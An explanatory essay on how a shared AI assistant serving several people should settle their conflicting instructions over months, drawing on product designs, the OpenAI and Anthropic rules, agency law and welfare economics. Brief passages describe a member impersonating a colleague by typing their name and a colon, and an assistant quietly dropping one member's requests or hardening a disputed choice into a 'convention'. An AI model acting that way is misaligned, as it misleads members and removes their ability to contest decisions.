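# How an AI assistant should serve a team whose members want conflicting things over months

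## One assistant, several people, many decisions

A shared assistant is an AI assistant or agent that takes instructions from several people, called its members, and acts for all of them. A family might use one to plan meals and holidays, and an office team might use one to keep its calendar, follow up on approvals and draft the weekly report. Sooner or later, two members will want things that cannot both happen, and the assistant must follow one of them, find a compromise or return the decision to them. People have long settled single conflicts by methods such as rank, a vote or a coin toss. When the same few people keep bringing conflicts to the same assistant for months, it also begins to matter who has been winning. Shared assistants are new, and most experiments on them last minutes or a few simulated days, so we still largely have to infer what happens over months.

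### Whom the assistant works for

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an assistant acts and whose instructions count. The term comes from the economics of delegation, where a principal hands a task to an agent, as a house owner does to an estate agent. The simplest setup has one principal. Each action *a* available to the agent has a utility *u*(*a*), a number for how well the outcome serves that principal, and the agent should pick the action with the highest utility. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of today's assistants are built on this single-principal setup, including many that deal with several people at once.

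An assistant that deals with several people is shared only if more than one of them is its principal. Suppose a manager's assistant writes to two colleagues to find an hour for a meeting. The colleagues supply information, and if one of them asks for a later slot, the assistant weighs the request as the manager would want. If all three shared the assistant, the same request would be an instruction from a principal, and the assistant would have to consider it in its own right.

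Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, fall on the personal side of this line. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls a dot "an extension of you", though the company also offers "specialist dots" to organisations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps its user, the organiser, rearrange the shifts. The volunteers surely have preferences about those shifts, but the dot works for the organiser. A personal Grok Bot, from the xAI business now named SpaceXSI, stays personal even when its owner brings it into a group chat. It can use what the owner told it in private, and everyone in the chat can read its replies, but according to SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots* only the owner can change its memory.

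### Shared assistants in use

In November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot of group chats, in which people could invite up to twenty others into one conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggested uses such as finding a restaurant to fit everyone's tastes and settling a friendly debate "with an impartial referee". ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in these chats or create new memories from them, so the conversation itself was the only record of a group's past choices. Nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since 9 July 2026, although members can still read their old ones, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

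Claude Tag works inside Slack, a messaging service organised into channels. Anthropic launched it in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and it is still in public beta. By default, anyone in a channel can give it a task, and anyone there can redirect a task that a colleague started. In Anthropic's example, Jordan asks for a summary of the work left before a product launch, and four minutes later Sam tells Claude to add the vendor quotes, which it does. Nobody objects, but if Jordan had wanted the quotes left out, Sam's request would have created a conflict in the middle of the task.

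Claude Tag's memory is also organised by channel, not by person. Anthropic says that, without being asked, Claude can save notes on conventions, decisions and who owns which task. Anyone in the channel can read, correct or remove these notes. One-to-one messages have separate notes.

SpaceXSI divided private from shared information differently when it launched Team Bots in September 2026. A team shares one Bot built around a role or a piece of work. According to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), each person has private conversations and separate memories, while the whole team shares the Bot's skills. The Bot can also learn things for the whole team, but its owner or a Manager must approve what it learns from teammates, a control that ordinary members of a Claude channel do not have over one another.

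OpenAI's other products for teams also vary. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that teams can build for long-running work. Shared projects have their own memory, which holds details that OpenAI expects to be useful when work returns to the same matter several times. The company's assistant for Slack and Microsoft Teams runs on an account owned by the organisation and does not automatically receive anyone's personal memories. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, it did not save or use any memory at launch.

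These choices about privacy also affect fairness, though the companies do not present them that way. With channel notes, one member can overwrite another member's standing instruction, and a note of what the channel decided may omit who opposed it. Claude can reread transcripts of earlier sessions but cannot search their full text, so someone would have to think to ask and name a period or topic. With separate memories, a Team Bot might hold one member's repeated complaints in that member's private memory, where the others cannot see them and the Bot should not reveal them. Neither design by itself tracks whose wishes have prevailed.

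### Why models start from one person

The language models inside these products learned to converse from transcripts in which each message has a role. The usual roles are "system" for standing instructions from whoever set the assistant up, "user" for the person asking, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Some developers have added others, such as "developer", but these don't distinguish one end user from another. When several people write to the assistant, the product typically puts all their messages in the user role and labels each with a name in the text. Yang and colleagues call this a serialised format, as opposed to a native one, in which each person would have a separate role. The interfaces they tested had no native format, so they identified speakers in the text in three ways: a phrase such as "Ana says", a name followed by a colon, and explicit tags around each person's words.

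A name written this way is just text to the model, which has to work out who is speaking from the same text that contains the requests and keep track of who said what as the conversation grows. If a member starts a line with a colleague's name and a colon, the text alone may give the model little reason to doubt that the colleague wrote it. The surrounding software records which account sent each message, and careful developers can use that record to label speakers reliably. Even with reliable labels, the model still needs a way to handle disagreements between speakers.

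Training adds to the problem. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that gives each answer a single score, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Yang and colleagues point out that this usually reduces everyone's preferences to one reward that doesn't explicitly represent who wanted what.

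Fitting one reward model to several raters can hide the fact that one of them is always outvoted. A common form of reward model sets the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of X minus the reward of Y. If two thirds of all comparisons favour X, the best-fitting d is ln 2, or about 0.69. That value is the same whether two raters always prefer X and a third always prefers Y, or all three waver and choose X two times in three. A model that simply maximises this reward gives answer X every time in both cases, even though only the first group has a permanent minority.

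A capable model can still serve several people by reading the names and job titles in its prompt and applying a rule it has been given. The 26 models that Yang and colleagues tested showed some of this ability without special training, but they also failed seriously once instructions conflicted. Yang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for those failures, based on chat formats and rewards. However, a comparison of three ways to write names into text cannot show whether native roles would prevent them.

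### Utility, authority and the count of wins

Each member has their own utility, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Yang and colleagues let a member's utility cover privacy and the success of the task as well as the member's preferences. This is sensible because a person can get the decision they wanted and still be worse off if the assistant told everyone why they wanted it. With several members, the assistant can no longer just pick the action with the highest number, since an action may be best for one member and worst for another. Someone has to supply a rule for trading one member's utility against another's.

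That rule often includes authority, a member's recognised right to decide a matter. Authority may come from general rank, such as heading a department, or cover only a named area. A junior accountant, for example, may settle questions about expense claims even when the head of design disagrees. Yang and colleagues give each of their simulated users a level from 1 to 10, which represents general rank well but authority over a named area less well. Authority is distinct from utility, since someone with no right to decide where the office moves may have the longest journey to it.

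A decision is contested when at least two members want incompatible things. If Sam wants the vendor quotes in the summary and Jordan has no view, the decision is not contested. The simplest record of a series of decisions is each member's satisfaction count, the number of past decisions that went the way that member wanted. It is easy to compute and to explain to the members, but it doesn't reflect how much each decision mattered. A member who gets their way on ten choices of lunch venue but not on the one decision about redundancies has a count of ten out of eleven.

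### Three sources of conflict

Two members' wishes can conflict for different reasons, and the reason affects what a good assistant should do. They may simply differ in taste. If one likes meetings in the morning and the other in the late afternoon, more information wouldn't make them agree. The assistant can only look for a compromise or decide whose taste to follow this time.

Team members may instead differ in their beliefs about facts. Two engineers both want a release that does not crash, but one believes a new software library is stable and the other believes it will fail under load. The assistant can test the library or look up its record of faults. Giving each engineer a turn would be a poor remedy, because if the library is faulty, the team would still install it half the time. Over months of shared work, the assistant can see whose predictions come true and learn whose judgment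 to trust on which subject.

The third source of disagreement is that some members are more patient than others. Suppose a team can have a benefit worth 10 now or one worth 15 in twelve weeks, and everyone accepts both figures. A member who discounts future benefits by 5 per cent a week values the later one at 15 × 0.95¹², or about 8.1, and prefers the 10 now. A colleague who discounts by 1 per cent a week values it at about 13.3 and prefers to wait. They agree about the facts and want the same kind of benefit, so neither a test nor an appeal to common goals will settle their disagreement.

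Real disputes mix these three kinds of disagreement. Members who disagree about whether to fix old faults or build a new feature may differ on how bad the faults are, how soon they want results and which work they enjoy. An assistant can partly separate these differences by asking whether the members would still disagree if they accepted the same forecast, and then whether they would still disagree if all the results also arrived on the same day. Any disagreement that remains is mostly about taste.

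### Ana, Ben and Chloe

A small example shows the difficulty of making many decisions. Ana, Ben and Chloe share an assistant that makes one contested choice a week for 12 weeks. Ana and Ben always want option X, and Chloe always wants option Y. For example, X could be holding the weekly planning meeting in the morning and Y holding it in the late afternoon. The three have equal authority, report their wishes honestly, and disagree only because their tastes differ. Each gets a utility of 1 in a week when the assistant chooses the option they want and 0 otherwise.

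Under majority rule the assistant picks X every week. After 12 weeks Ana and Ben each have a satisfaction count of 12 and Chloe has 0. Chloe's dry spell, the unbroken run of decisions that went against one member, covers the whole period. But someone who looked only at week 7 would see three equal votes and a two-to-one result. The assistant would also pick X every week if it added up utilities, because X yields 2 points a week and Y yields 1. Picking X every week yields 24 points in total, while giving Chloe her choice in four of the 12 weeks would yield 20.

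Majority rule is less harsh on any one person when the lone dissenter changes. In a different group of three, where chance picked the dissenter each week, a given member would lose about four of 12 votes, and the probability of that member losing all 12 would be one in 531,441. Chloe always loses because the group uses majority rule and its split never changes. An assistant that starts afresh each week cannot tell the two groups apart, because both vote two to one every week.

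An assistant that tracks how often each person gets their way may still miss the pattern if it includes decisions that nobody disputed. Suppose that over the same 12 weeks it also makes 40 routine decisions on which all three people agree. Chloe's preferred option is then chosen in 40 of 52 decisions, or 77 per cent, which looks good even though Chloe lost all 12 disputed decisions.

What the three agreed beforehand also matters. A member is systematically ignored if they lose, or the assistant overlooks them, more often than their authority and the agreed rule explain. If Ana, Ben and Chloe knowingly chose majority rule for the meeting time, the rule explains all 12 of Chloe's defeats, and any complaint is about the rule. If they never chose a rule, and the assistant drifted into following whichever request more people made, no agreement explains the defeats. The assistant's memory can make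 that drift hard to notice. After three or four weeks, it might save a note that the planning meeting is in the morning and stop asking. Its records would then show the time as a settled convention, even though the members had disagreed about it.

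## Whose instructions prevail: developers' rules and the law of agency

When Ana asks for a morning meeting and Chloe asks for an afternoon one, the assistant's response depends partly on the rules its developer trained it to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their rules at length. Both companies wrote mostly about conflicts between a business that builds a product and a person who uses it, and much less about conflicts between two people who use it together.

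### OpenAI's chain of command

The *Model Spec* (2025) is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, every instruction has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root |
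| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model | Root and system |
| User | The people who use the application | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, such as those on style | Any higher level, even by implication |

Text in a web page, a file or a quotation has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. The model gathers every instruction that might apply. It drops any that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level contradicts, and any that looks like a mistake. It then follows the rest.

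The rule about later messages suits one person who changes their mind. Someone who asks for a table for six and then writes "make it eight" wants eight. But the members of a shared assistant normally all write at the user level, and OpenAI's levels don't distinguish between users. Suppose Ana asks at 9.00 for a morning meeting and Chloe asks at 9.05 for an afternoon one. Read literally, the rule requires the model to drop Ana's request, because Chloe's later message at the same level contradicts it. If Ana repeats her request at 9.10, the meeting moves back to the morning, so the outcome depends on who writes last before the assistant acts.

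This rule could happen to treat Chloe better than majority rule does. If each of the three colleagues were equally likely to write last each week, she would get her afternoon meeting in about four of the 12 weeks. But in a real team, the order of messages depends on people's habits. If the assistant books the room at five on Friday and Ben is always the last to leave his desk, Ben can decide every time. Members who notice this will start repeating their requests so that theirs come last.

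Recent messages also have an advantage when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to read. The software cuts the conversation, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and users may not know what was removed. A standing request that Chloe made in March could disappear by June without anyone overruling it.

A model need not be so literal, because OpenAI asks it to respect the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. A sensible reader would see that Chloe cannot withdraw a request that Ana made, but the model still has no way to choose between Ana and Chloe. The developer can supply one, for example by stating in the developer's message that the team votes on meeting times. A late message from Chloe would then conflict with a higher-level instruction, so the model would not follow it. The members cannot set such a rule above their own messages unless one of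 them also controls the developer's message.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company settles conflicts between instructions by their source. If OpenAI trained models to obey whichever instructions it considered best for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. This is a fair reason for a company to stay out of its customers' disputes. But when two family members want different things, the assistant still needs a rule for choosing between them, and favoring the latest message also affects whose wishes count.

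OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions give no answer. Instructions often give no answer when team members disagree. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI's note on the revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on context, memory, personalisation, human agency and oversight, but no rule for users who disagree with each other. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on the four revisions from September 2025 to August 2026 list no such rule either.

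Some of the new guidance would still help. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants the model to check with people when they might regret a request, rather than decide for them based on its own prediction. In a team, a model could apply this by telling Ana that Chloe asked for the afternoon before it books either slot. If both then insist, the model still has no rule for choosing between them.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that under the new guidance on memory, preferences the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. This keeps one person's past habits from overriding their current request, but in a team it favours whoever is present. If Chloe is on leave, and the assistant has only inferred from months of messages that she cannot manage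 mornings, an explicit request from Ana for a morning meeting overrides that inference. The model should also not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to, which would help prevent it from treating a few weeks of morning meetings as a settled convention.

OpenAI also wants the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately, while keeping private facts from the wrong audience. In the example KIberblick describes, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. These aims can conflict in a team. If the assistant moved a deadline because of her pregnancy, it cannot fully answer a colleague who asks why.

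### Anthropic's three kinds of principal

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. It divides Claude's principals into Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are companies or individuals who build products on Claude, usually giving it standing instructions in a system prompt. Users are the people or AI agents who instruct Claude outside that prompt. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but this order is not strict because users keep some protections against operators.

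Claude treats a person as an operator or a user according to their role in the conversation, whatever position they hold elsewhere. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator, and a developer who builds an application and then chats with it is both operator and user. This is practical because Claude can usually tell whether an instruction came through the system prompt or the chat, but it cannot check a job title. Operators have also accepted Anthropic's usage policies and taken on responsibility for how their products use Claude.

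Within a team, the results can be odd. An intern who sets up the shared assistant is its operator, while the head of department who chats with it is a user. If the intern doesn't state in the prompt who outranks whom, Claude has little evidence of rank beyond what people say about themselves.

Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they cannot direct it to work against users' basic interests. Whatever an operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against users, such as collecting their data unlawfully.

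Claude's duty to tell users what it cannot help with is probably the most useful of these protections to a member who keeps losing. Suppose an operator told Claude to quietly drop all of Chloe's requests. Claude might decline to act on them, but it should not let her believe otherwise. She would then at least know to take the matter up with a person. She could still lose every decision, as long as Claude did not hide this from her.

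Anthropic's rules also cover several users at once. If the operator explains how to prioritise users and what authority each one has, Claude should generally follow that. One user may then be allowed to instruct Claude on some matters but not on others. In Anthropic's example, one person is in charge of a project's design and another is in charge of its resources. The company compares this to the norms of complex human organisations. Dividing authority by area fits the way many teams work much better than a single ranking does. But someone has to write down who has authority over what, and perhaps nobody has done so in a Slack channel where any member can redirect a colleague's task.

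### How human agents handle several principals

The law has rules for human agents who work for several people at once. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Two or more people can appoint one agent for the same matter, which makes them coprincipals. If the agent handles a transaction between its own principals, it must deal fairly and in good faith with each of them, tell each one that it acts for the others, and disclose facts that would reasonably affect their judgment. An assistant that arranges a shift swap between two nurses who share it is in much the same position. These duties would require it to be candid with both nurses, but would not determine which of them should work on Christmas Day.

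Two well-known American decisions about business partners come closer to that problem. Partners are agents of their partnership, and by default a majority of them decides ordinary business, so two partners who disagree have no majority. In *National Biscuit Company v. Stroud* (1959), one of two grocers told a supplier that he would not be responsible for any more bread, but the other kept ordering it. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held that the partnership had to pay because one partner could not take away the other's power to carry on ordinary business. In *Summers v. Dooley* (1971), one of two partners in a rubbish-collection business hired another worker over his partner's objection. The Supreme Court of Idaho refused to make the objecting partner share the cost.

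In both cases, the partner who wanted to change how the business ran lost. A literal reading of OpenAI's rule about later messages would often favour the person seeking change, because their request usually comes after the arrangement it would replace. But keeping things as they are also favours someone. If the assistant has spent a month booking morning meetings that nobody agreed to, leaving the calendar alone means Chloe loses again.

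Lawyers have more detailed rules. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most American states have adopted in some form, a lawyer can often represent several clients in the same matter if their interests broadly align and each gives informed consent. The lawyer should warn them at the start not to expect to keep relevant secrets from one another. If the conflict between the clients becomes serious enough, the lawyer will ordinarily have to stop acting for all of them rather than continue with whichever is more senior or persuasive.

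A shared assistant could copy much of this by telling members at the outset what it will pass on and leaving serious conflicts for them to resolve. But clients who lose a joint lawyer can each hire their own, while a team whose assistant steps back is left with whatever date is already in the calendar. Consent is also weaker at work, because employees can seldom refuse the assistant their employer has chosen.

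A company's lawyer usually has one client, the company, which acts through the people authorized to act for it. Under Rule 1.13, the lawyer ordinarily accepts their decisions even when a decision seems unwise. If the lawyer knows that an officer is breaking the law or a duty to the company in a way likely to cause it substantial injury, the lawyer generally has to take the matter higher, to the board if necessary. When an employee's interests conflict with the company's, the lawyer must also explain to the employee that the company is the client.

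An assistant modelled on the joint lawyer serves Ana, Ben and Chloe and owes something to each of them. An assistant modelled on the company lawyer serves the team as a body, and Chloe's wishes count only as far as they help the team or the team's rules give her a say. If the team does excellent work while Chloe loses 12 decisions in a row, the assistant has served the team well but may have failed her.

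At work, it usually makes sense to treat the organisation as the principal, because the employer pays for the assistant and is responsible for what it does. A household has no comparable body separate from its members, so its assistant should serve the members themselves. In either case, members should know whom the assistant serves before they confide in it.

Treating the organisation as the principal doesn't settle who speaks for it. Yang and colleagues built a set of tests called Muses-Bench. In one group of its scenarios, described in *Org-Agent* (2026), the assistant must reject any instruction that conflicts with the group's stated objective or loses to a higher-ranking user's instruction. The objective represents the organisation's interests, and the ranking decides between the people who speak for it. Teams rarely have an objective precise enough to settle conflicts without a ranking;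 "Launch a good product soon", for example, is compatible with several deadlines.

### A deadline decided by rank

Suppose Dana, Priya and Femi share an assistant that keeps the schedule for a new online shop. Dana, the manager, wants it to open on 1 June because she promised a customer that date. Femi, the engineer, wants 29 June because he expects card payments to need four more weeks of testing. Priya holds the budget and can pay contractors for two extra weeks, so she prefers 15 June. Each of them likes a date less the further it is from their own choice.

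If rank decides, the shop opens on 1 June. In Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues tell models to put the user with higher authority first when two users' instructions conflict, and to satisfy everyone when they don't. *Harness-MU* (2026) develops the idea in a prompt for a mediator, a model that plans how to treat each user's request. The mediator marks the highest-ranking users' requests "follow". It marks a lower-ranking user's request "partial_follow" if it is compatible with theirs and "defer" if it is not. Under this scheme, Femi would not get his extra weeks, but the assistant could still grant his request to test card payments first.

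There is a good case for letting Dana decide. She answers to the customer and her own superiors for the date, and if the launch goes badly, everyone will know the decision was hers. The assistant can also act without waiting for three people to agree. Simulations offer some indirect support. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when several agents shared a budget, though each user had a separate agent. Group food orders needed a different remedy, which was to block the agents from ordering until they had read their messages.

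But Dana's rank gives her no special knowledge of how long the testing will take. If Femi is right about the four weeks, the assistant will have scheduled the opening of a shop that cannot safely take payments. Even if models followed ranks perfectly, the same people would keep winning, and Femi might go a year without winning a dispute over a deadline. An assistant that goes by seniority alone can entrench senior members' existing power, so the others need a way to contest its decisions.

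An assistant may also enforce rank more strictly than the manager would. Dana may have only a mild preference for 1 June, and she might have given way as soon as Femi explained the problem. The assistant can see from the rank of 10 beside her name that she is entitled to insist, but not whether she is insisting. A human secretary would often notice how strongly she felt, or ask her. An assistant that applies the ranking to every small conflict could overrule Femi dozens of times on matters that Dana would happily have left to him.

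Rank also can't settle a conflict between members of equal rank. The mediator in *Harness-MU* must mark every user at the highest level "follow", so two directors at that level with incompatible requests would both get that label. Their team would need another rule to decide between them.

### The same deadline among equals

If the three colleagues had one vote each, they would choose 15 June, because Priya and Femi prefer it to 1 June, and Priya and Dana prefer it to 29 June. It looks like a sensible compromise, but a company that pays Dana to make such decisions might reasonably object to her having only one vote.

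Equal standing makes more sense among people who share a home or own a business together, because none of them has agreed to take orders from another. An agent built for one person can fit badly into a shared home. *nanoMuse* (2026) describes Meta's personal agent, Muse, partly from a copy of the instructions it runs on. Muse works for one person, and under those instructions that person's authority over their household, devices and children's care is unconditional. A partner in the same house may have an equal right to decide when the children go to bed, but has no standing with the agent. If each parent had a Muse, each agent would have instructions to treat a different parent's authority as unconditional.

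Over many decisions, however, equal votes may not produce equal influence. If Dana, Priya and Femi disagree in the same way about 12 releases, the middle date wins every time. Priya has a satisfaction count of 12, while Dana and Femi have zero. Dana and Femi may mind less than Chloe did, since each gets a date two weeks from the one they wanted and avoids one four weeks away. The count doesn't reflect this, but it does show that only Priya ever gets exactly what she asks for.

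Votes also don't reflect what people know or how much they have at stake. If card payments need four weeks of testing, a majority for 15 June will not make them ready any sooner, so the assistant should check how long earlier tests took before it counts votes. In a household of two, a vote cannot settle a disagreement, so the couple need another method, such as taking turns or leaving some matters to one of them.

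### Dividing the decision by area

The company could instead give each person a different part of the decision. Dana would decide what it promises to customers, Priya what it spends, and Femi whether software is safe to release. Authority would go to the person who knows the subject and has to deal with the consequences. Anthropic's example of one user in charge of design and another in charge of resources follows the same idea. This arrangement would give Femi real power even though he is junior to Dana.

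But these powers leave no deadline that everyone can accept. Dana won't move the opening past 1 June, Femi won't release card payments before 29 June, and Priya won't pay contractors after 15 June. The assistant can ask whether they need a single date. The shop could open on 1 June and send customers invoices, while the contractors test card payments until 15 June and Femi's own staff finish the work by 29 June. This plan respects all three limits, and a ranking or a vote on the three dates would not have prompted the assistant to look for it.

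When no such plan exists, someone has to decide whether the deadline is mainly a question of promises, money or safety, and that decision determines who wins. If the assistant makes it, it could call every deadline a promise to a customer and follow Dana each time, while appearing to respect everyone's area. The team therefore needs a named person to settle overlaps. That person will often be Dana or her superior, so rank will still play some part.

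Members' areas of authority can also change over the months. Femi may move to another project, or the company may hire someone to run payments. An assistant that relies on a January list of those areas could keep treating Femi's objections as binding in September, or ignore the person who has taken over his job. Someone must keep the list current and tell the members when it changes.

Even so, divided authority has the strongest case in most workplaces, provided the team keeps each person's area up to date and names someone to settle overlaps. Under this arrangement, the assistant follows Dana only on matters that are hers to decide. Rank is still useful in an emergency, when a slow decision may be worse than a poor one. In a household, members should start as equals and divide authority only as far as they agree to.

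### Giving the losing member a way to object

Whichever arrangement a team chooses, a right to contest decisions is of little use to members who don't know a decision went against them. If Femi asks for four more weeks and the assistant just publishes a schedule with 1 June on it, Femi may think it misunderstood him. The assistant should tell him that it received his request but followed Dana's, and which rule it applied. The mediator in *Harness-MU* already writes a one-sentence note on how it resolved each conflict. An assistant could show a version of that note to the person whose request it deferred, leaving out anything another member told it in confidence.

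Femi also needs someone to appeal to other than Dana, who made the decision he objects to. The company lawyer's duty to take serious wrongdoing to a higher authority offers a model, although that duty doesn't extend to ordinary disagreements about testing. A team could let members appeal when a decision would be hard to reverse, or when the assistant has applied someone's authority outside their area. Allowing appeals on every small matter would remove much of the speed that made deciding by rank attractive.

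Appeals against single decisions can still fail to reveal a pattern. Dana may have had the authority to set each of the 12 deadlines and a decent reason every time, so Femi could lose all 12 appeals. To show that the assistant had overlooked his requests more often than Dana's authority explained, he would need a record of the whole series, including requests the assistant never put to her.

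## Theory of combining members' wishes into one objective

An assistant could score every option by how well it serves all the members and choose the highest-scoring one, rather than letting rank, votes or areas of authority determine who decides. A welfare function is a rule that combines the members' utilities into one such score. A developer can write a welfare function into the assistant's instructions or use it as a reward in training. Someone first has to choose which function to use, though, and common ones can rank the options differently even in a small decision.

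### Four welfare functions

Suppose Dana, Priya and Femi have a spare week after their online shop opens. Dana wants to spend it on a demonstration for a customer. Femi wants to repair the payment code, and Priya agrees because refunds for failed payments come out of her budget. Their assistant is considering four plans. The table gives each member's utility from 0 to 10, followed by the sum, product and lowest of the three numbers.

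| Plan | Dana | Priya | Femi | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 2 | 10 | 9 | 21 | 180 | 2 |
| Repairs and a short demonstration | 4 | 7 | 8 | 19 | 224 | 4 |
| Half repairs, half demonstration | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 150 | 5 |
| Demonstration only | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 20 | 1 |

The first member's utility from plan a is u₁(a), the second member's is u₂(a), and so on up to uₙ(a). The weighted sum is W(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a), where each member's weight w sets how much their utility counts. If all three weights are 1, the assistant chooses the repairs-only plan, which has the highest sum but leaves Dana with a utility of 2.

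The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is W(a) = u₁(a) × u₂(a) × … × uₙ(a), where each utility is a member's gain over what they would have if the group reached no agreement. Under this objective, the assistant chooses repairs and a short demonstration. Compared with repairs only, this doubles Dana's utility but lowers Priya's by 30 per cent and Femi's by 11 per cent. The product rises because it depends on proportional changes, so a small gain for someone who has little can outweigh a larger loss for someone who has a lot.

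A third welfare function is the utility of the worst-off member, W(a) = min(u₁(a), …, uₙ(a)). An assistant that maximizes this function splits the week in half, since every member then gets a utility of at least 5. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a related principle for judging whole societies.

Under strict priority by rank, the assistant compares plans by Dana's utility alone, using Priya's only to break ties and Femi's only to break any that remain. It therefore chooses the demonstration. Yang and colleagues treat strict priority as a special case of the weighted sum. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 would reproduce it exactly, because one more point for Dana would outweigh ten more for each of her colleagues. Yang and colleagues fixed the weights in their tests in advance and left weights that vary with the task to future work.

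Less extreme weights also matter a great deal. If Priya and Femi each have a weight of 1, raising Dana's weight above 2 moves the choice straight from her least favourite plan to her favourite. A manager who asks to "count a bit more" than the others might therefore get either their favourite plan or their least favourite, depending on the exact weight.

In the case of Ana, Ben and Chloe, two of these functions, the product and the lowest utility, can't guide the choice of meeting time for a single week. Either Chloe gets 0 or both her colleagues do, so both functions equal 0 whichever time the assistant picks. They can only distinguish between plans that cover several weeks, just as proportional rules require a series of decisions.

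### Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the weighted sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The argument concerns choices between lotteries, which are options whose possible results have known probabilities. A person's expected utility from a lottery is the average of their utilities from its possible results, weighted by probability.

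Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states Harsanyi's theorem with three assumptions. Each member's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility, and so does the group's overall ranking. The overall ranking also satisfies a Pareto condition: if nobody considers lottery A worse than lottery B, and at least one person considers it better, then A ranks above B. Harsanyi proved that any overall ranking that meets these conditions matches the ranking given by some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with a positive weight for everyone.

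The spare week shows why the worst-off rule cannot meet all three conditions. Suppose the assistant offers a lottery with a three-in-four chance of repairs and a short demonstration, and a one-in-four chance of the demonstration only. Dana and Priya each have an expected utility of 5.5 and Femi has 6.5, so all three prefer the lottery to splitting the week in half. If the assistant scores each result by its worst-off member and then averages, the lottery gets 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. The split week scores 5, so the assistant would choose it even though all three members prefer the lottery.

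The assistant could instead score each option by the lowest expected utility of any member. The lottery would then score 5.5 and beat the split week. But it would also score higher than both of its possible results, which score 4 and 1, and that can't happen in a ranking by expected utility. The weighted sum has neither problem, and the split week would not rank first under any choice of weights.

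Greaves notes that several critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, doubt the assumption that a group's overall ranking should follow expected utility. When two nurses both want Christmas off, many people think it is better to draw lots than to give the day to one of them, even though one nurse gets the day off either way. If they are right, a lottery can be better than any of its possible results because it gives everyone a chance.

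The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a separate objection. Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices between lotteries, and Sen and Weymark argue that he never showed that these numbers measure how well people's lives go. Greaves replies that the older idea of well-being had no exact scale, so the objection is largely about words. However, Greaves accepts that the theorem does not determine the weights, which is a large gap for a shared assistant because the weights set how much each member counts.

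### Comparing one member's utility with another's

The table assumes that a point for Dana equals a point for Femi, which nobody's choices between lotteries can establish. If Dana's scores were tripled to run from 0 to 30, she would make the same choices. The sum would then favour the demonstration only, which would score 33. The worst-off rule would favour repairs and a short demonstration, where the lowest utility would be 7. The product and the strict ranking would pick the same plans as before.

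The product has a different weakness. If Dana added 5 to each of her original scores, the sums would keep their order, but the product would now favour repairs only. An assistant that uses the product therefore needs to know what zero means for each member. Zero could, for example, stand for what that member would do with the week if the team couldn't agree.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains which comparisons each rule needs. A sum requires comparing gains and losses between people, such as what Dana gains and what Priya loses when the team switches plans. The worst-off rule requires comparing people's levels of utility to establish who is worse off. Harsanyi thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons. People make them when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and their judgments are meaningful even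 though they make mistakes. He was less confident about judging enjoyment that one cannot share, such as other people's pleasure in very obscure abstract art.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparing utilities between people, although many modern economists reject such comparisons. Ng draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice.

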